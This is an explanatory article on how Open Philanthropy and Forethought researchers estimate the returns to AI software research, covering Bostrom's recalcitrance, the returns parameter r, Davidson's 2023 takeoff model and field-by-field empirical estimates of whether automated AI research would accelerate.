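# Estimates of the returns to AI software research by Open Philanthropy and Forethought

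## What recalcitrance and the returns parameter measure

The returns to AI software research are the gains in AI software that follow from a given increase in research effort. Software here means everything that improves AI other than more computing power: algorithms, data, training methods and the tools that engineers build around a model. Interest in the subject comes from a 1965 conjecture by the mathematician I. J. Good. He argued that a machine better than any human at intellectual work could design a still better machine, and he called the result an intelligence explosion. Each generation of AI can do more research than the last, but each further improvement is harder to find, so the process would speed up only if research capacity grew fast enough to outweigh the added difficulty.

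Three works estimate how fast AI could advance as it automates more work. Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, published by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) in 2023, estimates how long AI would take to go from automating a fifth of cognitive tasks to automating all of them. Two 2025 papers from the research organisation Forethought focus on software. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Eth and Davidson, examines whether progress would accelerate on fixed hardware once AI does all AI research. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by Davidson and Houlden, simulates how fast and how far it would go. All three works present their numbers as rough.

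The question has become less hypothetical. At the AI company Anthropic, AI systems wrote a few per cent of the approved code in January 2025 and over 80% by May 2026, according to company figures cited by Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

### Bostrom's equation

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the race a simple form in chapter 4 of *Superintelligence* (2014):

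rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the amount of this effort needed per unit of added intelligence. In symbols, dI/dt = O/ρ, where I is intelligence, O is optimization power and ρ is recalcitrance. Bostrom regarded the expression as qualitative, and Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, points out that he gave no units for any of the three quantities.

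In one of the two cases Bostrom worked out, the system supplies all the effort itself, so O = I, and recalcitrance stays at a constant k. Then dI/dt = I/k, so intelligence grows exponentially with a fixed doubling time.

In the other case, outside researchers supply a constant effort c, and the system's capacity doubles every 18 months, roughly the historical pace of hardware and software combined. For constant effort to produce exponential growth, recalcitrance must fall in inverse proportion to intelligence, ρ = 1/I. If the system then adds its own effort to that of the researchers, dI/dt = (c + I)I. From the moment when the system contributes as much as the researchers, the next doubling takes 7.5 months, a thousandfold gain takes 17.9 months, and intelligence becomes infinite at 18 months. Bostrom added that the assumption about recalcitrance must fail as the system approaches the physical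 limits of information processing, if not sooner.

He thought recalcitrance might well drop around the human level. A single missing insight could delay human-level AI for years, and the first system to incorporate it could then skip the intermediate levels. A general reasoning component could go unused as long as specialised components beat it at every task, then raise the whole system's performance once it overtook them. A machine that read with a child's understanding at a computer's speed could absorb the Library of Congress in weeks. Once human-level software exists, its owners can buy more computers and run more copies.

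The library argument is weaker now because developers train their models on internet text long before those models can do research unaided. Chan and colleagues also report that after 2028 new text will probably accumulate too slowly to sustain even today's pace of improvement.

Bostrom also gave reasons why recalcitrance might rise. Designers tend to make the easiest improvements first. For whole brain emulation, the running of a particular human brain as a computer program, he expected recalcitrance to fall sharply after the first success and then climb again as engineers removed the worst inefficiencies and used up the most promising variations. Benthall is mistaken in writing that Bostrom never mentions recalcitrance increasing with intelligence. Bostrom even allowed for a fast takeoff under moderately increasing recalcitrance, provided that optimization power grew quickly enough. Benthall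 does show that if optimization power and recalcitrance both rise linearly with intelligence, their ratio settles at a constant and growth ends up linear instead of exponential. The outcome therefore depends on the shape of the recalcitrance curve, which Bostrom conceded nobody had yet characterised well.

### The returns parameter

Eth and Davidson replace the curve with a single number, the returns parameter r, which is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Cumulative effort includes all the work ever done in the field, so doubling the number of researchers does not immediately double it.

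In the simplest case, a "doubling" of software means that the same hardware can run twice as many copies of the AI. An improvement in ability or thinking speed also counts as a doubling if it raises the AI's research output as much as doubling the number of copies would. Eth and Davidson admit that this unit is unclear for the period before AI can do all the research.

They explain the threshold with a toy model in which research consists of writing papers. One AI writes one paper a month, and after two papers the same hardware can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen, the doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, the doublings last 2 months, 1.5 months, a little over 1 month and so on, and infinitely many doublings would take only 8 months in total.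 Research gets harder in both cases, but because the workforce doubles each time, progress slows only if the number of papers per doubling more than doubles.

The same reasoning works for r. If software doubles r times whenever cumulative work doubles, then one doubling of software requires cumulative work to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last, with twice as many workers to do it. The time per doubling changes by a factor of 2^(1/r) / 2, so doublings slow down when r is below 1 and speed up when r is above 1.

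Eth and Davidson assume the first doubling takes one month and ignore efficiency lost by working in parallel. At r = 0.7, each doubling needs 2.69 times the work of the last, so it takes 35% longer: 30 days, then 41, 55, 74 and 100. At r = 3, each doubling needs only 1.26 times the work of the last and takes 63% as long: 30 days, then 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8. If r never changed, the second series would total about 81 days, at which point software would be infinitely good. In reality, r would decline as software neared whatever limits the hardware imposes.

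Progress can still be fast for a while when r is below 1. The five doublings at r = 0.7 are a gain of about 30-fold in under a year. Eth and Davidson consider this broadly comparable to their rough estimate of recent growth in the capacity of the leading systems, about 64-fold a year, which includes growth in hardware. If r were exactly 1, growth would stay exponential. An r of exactly 1 seems too much of a coincidence to take seriously, but they suggest that people might keep growth close to exponential by restraining progress whenever it felt too fast and easing the restraints whenever it felt too slow, much as lockdowns were imposed and lifted as COVID case numbers rose and fell.

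Eth and Davidson support using a single number, r, to describe the relation by arguing that researchers find the easier ideas first and that each idea tends to improve software by some proportion. Together, these suggest a fixed ratio between doublings of effort and doublings of software. They also point to manufacturing, where costs in many industries fall by a steady percentage with each doubling of cumulative output, a pattern that has held for decades for transistors and solar panels. This evidence is indirect, and they list the assumption of a constant r among the likelier sources of a mistake that would overturn their analysis. A constant r also can't represent the sudden jumps that Bostrom had in mind, such as one caused by a missing insight that arrives late.

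### The law of motion

Davidson and Houlden reach the same threshold from a standard equation in the economics of growth. The economist Charles Jones introduced it in 1995 to describe how technology advances when ideas become harder to find, and Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how modellers adapted it to AI. In the Forethought version, software evolves according to

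dS/dt = a R^λ S^(1−β)

R = (bL)^α (cC)^(1−α)

with L proportional to S.

S is the level of software, and dS/dt is the speed at which it improves. R is the research input, which combines cognitive labour L with C, the computing power available for experiments. C stays fixed. The constants a, b and c set the units and the starting speed. The three exponents do the real work:

- λ (lambda) captures stepping on toes, the loss of efficiency when more researchers work in parallel. Doubling the research input multiplies the speed of progress by 2^λ, which is less than two if λ is below 1.
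- β (beta) captures how quickly improvements get harder to find. For a given research input, the percentage growth rate of software falls as S^(−β).
- α (alpha) is the weight of labour relative to experiments. Doubling labour while computing power stays fixed multiplies R by only 2^α.

The formula for R also fixes the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace another, at 1. Davidson and Houlden flag this as an important assumption.

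The last condition, that labour grows in proportion to software, completes the feedback loop. With a constant number of researchers and a positive β, software would grow more slowly than exponentially, but under this condition the workforce grows with every improvement. The proportionality follows almost directly from the definition of a doubling of software. Ord observes that a model centred on efficiency describes an explosion of labour more than one of intelligence. He treats it as something like a lower bound, because AI could also do research on becoming smarter. His point applies less to Davidson and Houlden, who convert gains in ability into equivalent numbers of copies, though that conversion is speculative.

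The threshold takes only a little algebra. Substitute the labour condition into the other two equations and gather everything constant, including C, into a single constant K:

dS/dt = K S^(1+λα−β)

Dividing by S gives the growth rate, K S^(λα−β). The doubling time is inversely proportional to the growth rate, so it varies as S^(β−λα). When software doubles from S to 2S, the time needed for the next doubling changes by a factor of

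2^(β−λα)

Doublings get faster if this factor is less than 1, which happens when λα is greater than β. Davidson and Houlden write the condition as a ratio:

r_cog = λα/β > 1

r_cog is the form of r that counts only cognitive labour and holds computing power for experiments, C, fixed. It still fits the definition in terms of doublings. If labour grows exponentially while C is constant, the equations imply that software comes to grow λα/β times as fast as labour, so each doubling of labour brings λα/β doublings of software.

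The ratio depends heavily on what counts as effort. If computing power for experiments doubled along with labour, α would drop out and the ratio would be λ/β. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses this version and calls it "returns to research". Davidson and Houlden's median estimates correspond to λ = 0.6, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, which makes λ/β equal to 2.4 and r_cog equal to 1.2. Papers also define r differently. Ord uses it for the exponent 1+λ−β, which crosses 1 at the same point as λ/β but otherwise takes different values.

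Eth and Davidson's example fits the same formula with λα = 1, meaning no crowding and no drag from fixed computing power. With λα at the median of 0.3, each doubling takes 9% longer than the last if r_cog is 0.7, and 13% less time if r_cog is 3. The threshold between slowing and accelerating progress is the same as in their example, but the pace changes more gradually on either side of it. At the median r_cog of 1.2, each doubling takes about 3.4% less time than the one before. If r_cog stayed at that value, software would have to double 20 times, a millionfold improvement, before the pace of progress doubled.

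Taken literally, an r_cog above 1 implies that software (S) becomes infinite in finite time. Ord shows that this result depends on raising S to a fixed power. If progress instead followed dS/dt = S log S, software would grow faster than any exponential but remain finite at every finite time. It is therefore safer to infer from an r_cog above 1 that progress will accelerate than to infer a date for the singularity.

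### From one concept to the other

Davidson and Houlden cite Bostrom only on the speed of the transition to superintelligence, and they never use the word recalcitrance. The connection between the two concepts is nonetheless implicit in their equations. Let the level of software S stand for Bostrom's intelligence and raw labour L for his optimization power. Recalcitrance is then L divided by dS/dt. Since L grows in proportion to S, and dS/dt in proportion to S^(1+λα−β),

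ρ is proportional to S^(β−λα)

The exponent r_cog governs the doubling time. Recalcitrance falls when r_cog is above 1 and rises when it is below 1. When r_cog equals 1, recalcitrance is constant and growth is exponential, which is the case Bostrom describes.

His accelerating case is extreme. Recalcitrance falls as 1/I only if λα−β = 1. Since neither λ nor α can exceed 1, this requires no crowding, no drag from fixed computing power, and improvements that never get harder to find. Benthall's case of linear growth is extreme in the opposite direction. With λα = 0.3, it requires β = 1.3, or an r_cog of about 0.23. At Davidson and Houlden's medians, recalcitrance is very nearly constant, falling as S^(−0.05).

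Recalcitrance in this sense is different from the labour that each doubling takes. Labour per doubling is the size of the workforce multiplied by the doubling time, so it grows as S^(1+β−λα). With λ and α at most 1 and β positive, that exponent is always above zero, so each doubling takes more labour than the last whatever the value of r_cog. At the medians it takes about 1.93 times as much, but the workforce doubles, so the doubling finishes slightly sooner. Recalcitrance can therefore fall even while research gets harder in the ordinary sense.

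Part of the confusion arises because Bostrom did not specify a unit of intelligence. If one unit is one doubling of software, then recalcitrance is the labour needed per doubling, and it always rises in this model. One reason to use this scale is that Davidson and Houlden assume each doubling of effective compute (physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it) adds the same amount of capability. On this scale, progress accelerates if recalcitrance less than doubles when software doubles, which agrees with Bostrom's remark that a fast takeoff could still happen if recalcitrance rose moderately.

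The definition of effort matters just as much. Bostrom's optimization power is weighted by quality, so a reader might want to discount labour for crowding and for the fixed supply of computing power, using L^(λα) in place of L. Recalcitrance then varies as S^(β−1), so it falls as S rises whenever β is below 1, whatever the value of λα. If λα = 0.3 and β = 0.5, for example, r_cog is 0.6 and each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last, yet recalcitrance in this discounted sense falls steeply. Raw labour fits Bostrom's reasoning better, because his exponential case needs effort to rise in proportion to intelligence, and discounted labour rises more slowly.

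The parameter r_cog also covers less than recalcitrance does. Bostrom counted buying more computers as one way to make a system more intelligent, whereas r_cog holds hardware fixed. An r_cog below 1 would mean that software progress slows on a fixed stock of chips, but not necessarily on a growing one.

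## The 2023 Open Philanthropy model of AI takeoff

Bostrom used "takeoff" to mean the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at practically every cognitive task. Davidson's 2023 report focused on an earlier period, because he expected AI to have an enormous impact well before it reached human level. His period begins when AI can readily take over 20% of cognitive tasks and ends when it can readily take over every one.

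Davidson weights each task by what people earned doing it in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from rearranging their work around the AI, and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. Automating a task also requires enough chips to replace everyone who does it. The 20% threshold is somewhat arbitrary. A few isolated successes, such as driverless vehicles, might reach 5%, while AI that could automate 50% of tasks might already have transformed the economy. Davidson calls AI that can perform all the tasks artificial general intelligence (AGI).

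### The gap in effective compute

Davidson treated the problem as a distance divided by a speed. The distance is the ratio of the effective compute needed to train AGI to that needed to reach the 20% mark. He assumed that a large enough amount of computing power could have trained AGI even with 2020 algorithms, and that better software only reduces the amount needed. His best guesses were 10^36 arithmetic operations for AGI and 10^32 for the 20% mark, a gap of four orders of magnitude.

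Davidson had little evidence for that figure and considered anything from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible. The language model GPT-3 took roughly 300 times as much computing power to train as GPT-2. He guessed that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which suggests about five orders of magnitude. Extrapolating from the relation between brain size and IQ scores suggested about two.

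The speed is the growth rate of effective compute in the largest training run, which is a product of three things:

effective compute = software × computing power per dollar × dollars spent

Davidson expected investment to accelerate once governments and companies "woke up" to the value of AI, which he assumed would happen when AI could automate about 6% of tasks. Developers would then devote a fast-growing share of the world's AI chips to a single training run until that share reached a ceiling, while world spending on chips doubled about every three years. Adding the growth from better chips and software gave a total of about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first and 0.4 later, enough to cross the gap in around eight years without any help from AI itself.

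### One step of the Full Takeoff Model

To include that help, Davidson built a simulation called the Full Takeoff Model. The research organisation Epoch AI coded it and put it online, and Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the page on which readers can enter their own parameters. Somewhat simplified, each time step goes as follows:

1. Multiply software, computing power per dollar and spending to get the effective compute of the largest training run.
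2. Look up what share of tasks AI can now perform, and check that there are enough chips to run it on that scale.
3. Hand those tasks to AI, in software research, chip research and the wider economy, and move the human workers to the tasks that remain.
4. Add the research done in this step to the cumulative total, and raise software and computing power per dollar according to their returns.
5. Raise world output, and with it the budget for the next training run. Then start again.

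Suppose AI takes over half the tasks in research. The researchers now spend all their time on the other half, so each remaining task gets twice as much human labour. If AI merely keeps pace on its own half, research output doubles. AI can also do far more of its half than people ever did, but the human half then holds everything back. In the simplest version of the model, automating a fraction x of the tasks multiplies output by something between

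1/(1−x) and 1/(1−x)^3

At 20% automation, the boost is a factor of 1.25 to about 2. At 50% it is 2 to 8, and at 75% it is 4 to 64. The upper figure in each range is the cube of the lower, which reflects Davidson's guess at how badly a shortage of one kind of work holds back the rest, equivalent to an elasticity of substitution of about 0.67. These boosts are immediate and fade as faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner. The full model also sets aside some tasks that neither people nor AI can do, such as running experiments on chips.

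With Davidson's best-guess parameters, the full model takes about 12 years to cross the gap on human investment alone, which is longer than the eight-year sum because the model includes extra bottlenecks. Automation cuts the time to about five years.

### How the returns enter

In step 4, the returns parameter r converts research spending into progress. Davidson set r at 1.25 for software, so each doubling of cumulative spending on software research brings 1.25 doublings of software. He expected cumulative spending to grow by 25% a year after the wake-up. Software would then grow by 1.25 × 25%, or about 31% a year. These rates are continuously compounded, so software would double every ln 2 / 0.31 years, or about every 2.2 years.

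Chip research had much better returns. From 2006 to 2022, cumulative spending on it grew by 5.4% a year and graphics processors' computing power per dollar grew by 28% a year, which makes r about 5.2. If cumulative spending grew by 17% a year, computing power per dollar would grow by 88%. But decades of past research make up most of the cumulative total, so even if growth in annual spending jumped from 5% to 17%, growth in the total would take about eight years to pass 10%.

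The *Takeoff speeds report*, the long version of the work, shows where the 1.25 came from. For the output of software research, Davidson used OpenAI's finding that the computing power needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, had halved every 16 months, an efficiency growth rate of 52% a year. For the input, he used the estimate in Tamay Besiroglu's dissertation that research effort in computer vision had grown by 20% a year. Dividing 52% by 20% gives roughly 2.5.

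He then halved the result, following Bio Anchors, an earlier Open Philanthropy forecast by Ajeya Cotra. Cotra had argued that researchers get quick feedback on ImageNet, the image dataset used for the AlexNet figure, and would probably be slower at cutting the cost of a system that nobody had built yet.

Davidson called the numbers in this part of the report "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". Besiroglu had counted paper authors and weighted them by average scientific salaries in their countries. The number of authors is an imperfect guide to the number of full-time researchers, and national average salaries are a poor guide to the pay of newcomers, who are mostly young. On the output side, nobody could measure how fast the cost of training AGI was falling, so the estimate used one image benchmark as a proxy.

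The estimate of r depends heavily on the choice of field. Besiroglu's figure for natural language processing was 36% a year. Dividing 52% by 36% and halving the result gives an r of 0.72, below the threshold of 1 for accelerating progress. This estimate is no better than Davidson's, because it combines progress on images with effort on language, but it shows that the data leave r very uncertain. Davidson let r range from 0.8 to 5 in his simulations.

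In an online discussion of the report, Davidson defended the method by arguing that it agrees with simple trend extrapolation as long as research spending keeps growing at its historical rate. He argued that it departs from the trend only when spending grows faster or slower, in which case simple extrapolation would be wrong.

### The 2023 results

Epoch AI ran the model 10,000 times, drawing each parameter at random from a range between a conservative and an aggressive value. The median takeoff lasted 2.9 years, and the 10th and 90th percentiles were 0.8 and 12.5 years. Davidson then adjusted the results by eye to reach his own beliefs.

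| Percentile | Simulation (years) | Davidson's beliefs (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 3 |
| 80% | 7.6 | 10 |
| 90% | 12.5 | 20 |

The simulated median is shorter than the best-guess five years partly because a wide gap is impossible if AGI is easy to train, and because the simulation allowed for AI research being easier to automate than the rest of the economy. Davidson himself gave more weight to takeoffs of under a year, in case AI improved in a sudden jump, but otherwise lengthened the estimates to allow for delays in deploying AI and gathering data. He considered it a significant weakness that the model ignores whether companies would earn enough from AI to keep investing.

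Davidson tested which parameters mattered most by comparing the results at each one's conservative and aggressive values, holding the others fixed. Software returns ranked fourth, behind the computing power needed for AGI, the size of the gap and the penalty for doing research in parallel. They probably didn't rank higher partly because chips and spending also help to cross the gap until AI can do everything.

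Trent Kannegieter's *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023*, an outside review, accepts the model's basic feedback loop but argues for a much harsher penalty on parallel research, because rival companies and states duplicate each other's work and a boom attracts investors who know little about the field. The penalty is the exponent λ from the previous section. Lowering it from 0.7 to 0.1 means that doubling research effort speeds up progress by 7% instead of 62%, and delays full automation from 2040 to 2045 under the best-guess settings.

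In his reply to the review, Davidson conceded that his penalty for parallel work might be too small. But he argued that some of the apparent penalty in past data comes from salaries rising with demand, which his spending forecasts already excluded. Human recruits also get worse on average as a field expands, whereas copies of an AI do not. And if parallel work is so inefficient, developers gain a great deal by running fewer copies at higher speed, which makes the boost at AGI larger.

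Changing the penalty alone creates a further problem. If crowding was that severe in the past, researchers made the recorded progress despite it, so new ideas must be easier to find than Davidson estimated. Correcting that estimate too would partly offset the change to the penalty.

### The "software-only singularity"

Davidson gave less attention to what happens after AGI, but he thought superintelligence would probably follow within a year unless people deliberately slowed down. In a rough calculation, the *Takeoff speeds report* assumes that 20,000 good researchers double software every two years, so a doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. Allowing for research becoming 100 times harder by the time of AGI raises this to 4 million researcher-years.

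If developers train AGI with 10^32 operations over four months, then use a tenth of the same computing power to run it as a researcher, they can run 100 million copies at 10^16 operations per second each. Davidson estimated that the first doubling of software would take about a month. Simple division gives two weeks, though he warned against trusting the exact numbers.

Later doublings come faster only if r is above 1. Davidson thought it more likely than not that software progress would keep accelerating until AI's total cognitive output had grown by several orders of magnitude. He called this a "software-only singularity", and Forethought later called it a software intelligence explosion. The value of 1.25 supports that view only narrowly, since a fall of more than a fifth would bring r below 1, and Davidson expected r to decline over time. The original value of 2.5 leaves more room for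 r to decline.

Both figures come from a period when the field had at most tens of thousands of researchers, and crowding among 100 million AIs could be worse than anything in the data. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* also questions whether historical growth rates can show that the feedback loop would explode. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* draws a weaker conclusion from Davidson's work, that the evidence is mixed but returns could plausibly be high enough for such an explosion.

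Davidson named several obstacles. Software research might have become much harder by the time AGI arrives, or it might have to wait for expensive experiments or for training runs that last months. If AGI took very little computing power to train, developers might not have enough computing power to run many copies. He still expected superintelligence within a year.

Ord attaches more importance to delays of this kind. He defines the generation time as the time between one AI system and its improved successor. If that time cannot shrink towards zero, the level of software cannot reach infinity in a finite time, however large the improvement in each generation. Progress could accelerate for a while, but the acceleration would probably end once developers could no longer shorten the generation time. Progress could still be fast in Davidson's sense, because a few generations with large gains might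 be enough to reach superintelligence.

### What has dated

Davidson's forecasts date from 2023, and some of their inputs were already out of date then. He took a software doubling time of 2.5 years from Bio Anchors as a conservative assumption, yet wrote in the same report that AI software was doubling roughly every year. More recently, the computing power language models need for a given level of performance has been falling three- to fourfold a year, a doubling time of six to eight months. This doesn't by itself imply a higher r, which also depends on how fast research effort has grown. But Davidson estimated that assuming a shorter doubling time would bring AGI forward by two to five years.

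Davidson's model put the wake-up around 2034, an estimate that has also become outdated. In June 2023, five months after the draft report appeared, the blogger Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that this date was far too conservative. The simulations also excluded any set of parameters under which AI could already automate more than 5% of research and development. Anthropic's figures for AI-written code suggest that AI has since passed that mark, though coding is only part of research. The simulations' median date for full automation, 2043, depends on these older assumptions.

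### Several feedback loops at once

The argument about software holds hardware fixed, but AI could also design better chips and build more of them. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill considered all three feedback loops together in a March 2025 Forethought research note, *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* By their rule, progress accelerates if the values of r for the three loops add up to more than 1.

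This is because the amount of AI labour depends on software, the power of each chip and the number of chips multiplied together. If a doubling of cumulative effort brings 0.7 doublings of software and 0.6 doublings of chip technology, neither loop would accelerate alone, but together they would double AI labour 1.3 times. The rule assumes that effort grows at the same rate in every loop. It also leaves out how long each round takes, and building a chip factory takes years.

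For chip technology, Davidson and colleagues began with the 2023 figure of about 5. They lowered it to 3, assuming that human thinking makes up 60% of the inputs to chip research. Then they doubled it to 6, because better chips let developers train more capable AI as well as run more copies. Finally, they cut it to 4 because returns fall over time, and allowed for a further drop as chips approach physical limits. For chip production, they argued that twice as many robots can build twice as many new robots, so r should be about 1 even before anyone improves the robots, though scarce raw materials could lower it.

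They gave the software loop about a 50% chance of accelerating by itself, slightly less than Davidson's "more likely than not" in 2023. The chance was about 65% for chip technology alone and 80% for chip production alone. It was 75% for software and chip technology combined, and 90% for all three. These odds leave out regulation and other human limits.

The loops are not independent, because all of them weaken if extra intelligence does little to help research. If the software and chip technology loops were independent, the chance that at least one would accelerate on its own would already be 82.5%, higher than the 75% estimate for the pair.

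*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) later treated the question formally and added an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. This result holds despite bottlenecks as long as tasks are automated fast enough.

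## How the returns to software research are estimated

Most estimates of r start from the simple division that Davidson used in 2023, which is exact when software and research effort have both been growing exponentially for a long time:

r = λ/β = growth rate of software / growth rate of research effort

In computer vision, for example, the computing power needed to train a system to a given level of performance halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. If the number of researchers doubled every 13 months, r is 13/9, or about 1.4. In steady growth, cumulative effort rises at the same rate as current effort, so r can be estimated without adding up all past research.

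### The 2024 estimates by field

In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho tried to improve on simple division. For four fields, they took the rate of progress from earlier studies and measured research input by counting authors in OpenAlex, a database of academic publications. For computer vision, they counted everyone who had published a paper tagged with both computer vision and deep learning (the use of many-layered neural networks).

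The researchers had only one average rate of progress per field from earlier studies, which is too little to estimate the parameters by ordinary regression, so they used Bayesian inference. They added random fluctuations to the law of motion, started with very vague assumptions about its parameters, and gave more weight to the values that made the observed progress likely. Their 90% range for r was 0.03 to 37.5 before they used any data, and a single observation per field narrowed it considerably.

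They had much better data for computer chess, with 255 measurements of the efficiency of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, between 2013 and 2024. The input was the number of tests its developers ran per day, which measures experiments rather than people. With this data they could fit the parameters directly, using a model that allowed for sudden jumps like the one in 2020, when Stockfish began to evaluate positions with a neural network.

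| Field | Central estimate of r | 5th to 95th percentile | Simple division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 | 1.7 |
| Boolean satisfiability solvers (logic puzzles) | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 | 4.2 |
| Linear programming (optimisation) | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 | 1.5 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | standard error 0.15 | 2.4 |

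Chess has the best data of the five fields, and there simple division gives almost three times the fitted value. The other four fields have too little data to check for a similar error. Some of their inputs are also very rough. For example, the figure for satisfiability solvers assumes that efficiency doubled every two years, which Erdil and colleagues inferred from another paper's statement that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware.

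They warn that the percentile ranges understate the uncertainty, because the ranges hold only if the model is right and author counts are a good measure of effort. Even with 66 yearly observations of productivity in the US economy, they found no statistically significant evidence that the number of researchers affected progress at all. For computer vision, they could barely separate λ from β, with a 90% range for λ of 0.3 to 6. Values above 1 would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress, the opposite of the "stepping on toes" effect.

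### Eth and Davidson's adjustments

Eth and Davidson put most weight on the estimate for computer vision. The satisfiability, linear programming and chess programs in the data use little or no deep learning, and the figure for reinforcement learning measures how much data a system needs rather than how much computing power. They also report that an unpublished preliminary analysis by Epoch AI estimated that r is at least as high for language models as for computer vision.

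As a cross-check, they estimated r for algorithms in general. The median class of algorithms improved by 28% a year on large problems, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by around 7% a year, which suggests an r of about 4. They advise treating this estimate with particular caution.

The computer vision figure omits two kinds of progress. One is post-training, the changes developers make after the main training run, such as fine-tuning a model or giving it tools. Anthropic had informally estimated that post-training was worth a threefold increase in computing power each year, about as much as better training algorithms, so including it might double r. The other is improvement in what AI can do, as opposed to what it costs. Including this might double r again. Eth and Davidson settled on a range of about 1 to 4 for r.

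They then used their judgement to halve the estimate of r to between 0.5 and 2, because all this progress happened while computing power was growing quickly. More hardware made it possible to run more and larger experiments, and to invent algorithms that work only at large scale, where nobody had yet found the easy ideas. They expect r to be near the bottom of the range if progress needs large experiments, and higher if developers can get far with methods that need little computing power, such as better prompts.

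### Davidson and Houlden's chain

Davidson and Houlden of Forethought start from the same 1.4 and make five adjustments.

The largest increase in r comes from accounting for better capabilities. A developer who doubles training efficiency can train a more capable model for the same cost, which may be worth more than running twice as many copies of the old one. Small machine-learning experiments suggest that the more capable model is worth about 1.7 doublings of the number of copies, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. The estimate uses 2, which raises r to 2.8. Accounting for post-training then raises r to 4.

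In the next two steps, they account for fixed hardware. They lower r to 3 because computing power for experiments would no longer grow. They don't lower it further because they think the most important experiments need about as much computing power as the largest models. Those models have grown along with the hardware, so researchers can't run many more of these experiments than before.

They lower r again, from 3 to 1.7, because researchers would no longer have new scales of hardware to exploit. They base the size of this cut on two studies of image recognition. Epoch AI found that efficiency doubled every 9 months, but OpenAI, which held performance fixed, found that it doubled every 16 months. Multiplying 3 by 9/16 gives 1.7. The two studies also differ in method and in the years they cover, so the ratio may reflect more than hardware scale.

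Finally, r should fall as software approaches its effective limits, beyond which it cannot get more out of fixed hardware. Davidson and Houlden assume that those limits are ten orders of magnitude away and that r falls by 0.17 with each order of magnitude of progress, reaching zero at the limits. They expect about three orders of magnitude of progress by 2030, lowering r to 1.2 before the arrival of ASARA, their name for AI that can fully automate AI research.

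The last column below recalculates the result with one step left out.

| Adjustment | Factor | r after this step | Final r without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better capabilities | 2 | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| Post-training | 1.45 | 4 | 0.8 |
| No growth in computing power for experiments | 0.75 | 3 | 1.6 |
| Fixed scale of hardware | 0.56 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Returns worsen before ASARA | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.7 |

The median is above the threshold of 1 only if both upward adjustments are roughly right. It falls to 0.8 if post-training is left out. If the value of better capabilities is set to 1.7, as the machine-learning experiments suggest, the median is almost exactly 1. The uncertainty in the starting figure matters as much. Repeating the calculation with the 5th and 95th percentiles for computer vision gives 0.7 and 2.1.

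Davidson and Houlden allow for this with a wide range, from 0.4 to 3.6, which is a factor of three either side of the median of 1.2. They spread probability evenly over the range on a logarithmic scale, so about 58% of it lies above 1, which is why they estimate a roughly 60% chance that progress accelerates. If the median were 0.8 and the range still extended a factor of three either side, the chance would be about 40%.

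Because the value of better capabilities is speculative, they also estimated r from running costs alone. Better training methods usually reduce running costs less than training costs, so they lowered 1.4 to about 1. They then raised it to between 1 and 2 to account for other ways of making models cheaper to run, such as training a small model to imitate a large one. They concluded that r is fairly likely to exceed 1 even if AI only becomes cheaper and not more capable. But this check omits the three downward adjustments used in the main estimate, which would reduce the range to about 0.3 to 0.6. It therefore gives little independent support to the median of 1.2.

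### Why 1.25 and 1.2 are not the same result

The 2025 median of 1.2 is close to the 1.25 in Davidson's 2023 report but doesn't confirm it, because the two numbers measure different things. The input changed from research spending to cognitive labour with hardware fixed, and the output changed from training efficiency to the equivalent number of parallel copies of the AI. Davidson and Houlden count each doubling of training efficiency as two doublings of copies, so their 1.2 corresponds to about 0.6 in the older unit of output.

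The studies also differ on how fast research inputs grew. The author count that Erdil and colleagues used for computer vision must have grown by about 64% a year to give their simple ratio of 1.45, whereas Davidson assumed 20% growth in inputs. Using 64% in Davidson's calculation would lower his starting figure from 2.5 to 0.8. Part of the gap probably comes from how broadly each study defined the field, since a young speciality like deep learning grows quickly from a small base.

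### Authors, staff and computing power

Even an accurate count of authors can mismeasure research effort, because ideas move between fields. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses residual connections, a technique from computer vision, so a count of language researchers misses some of the relevant work. But a count of all AI researchers would include many people whose work is unrelated to language models. Critics suspect that a broader count would show slower growth in effort, and so a higher r, because universities have probably expanded more slowly than AI companies. That would matter less if few academic ideas work at the scale of the largest models.

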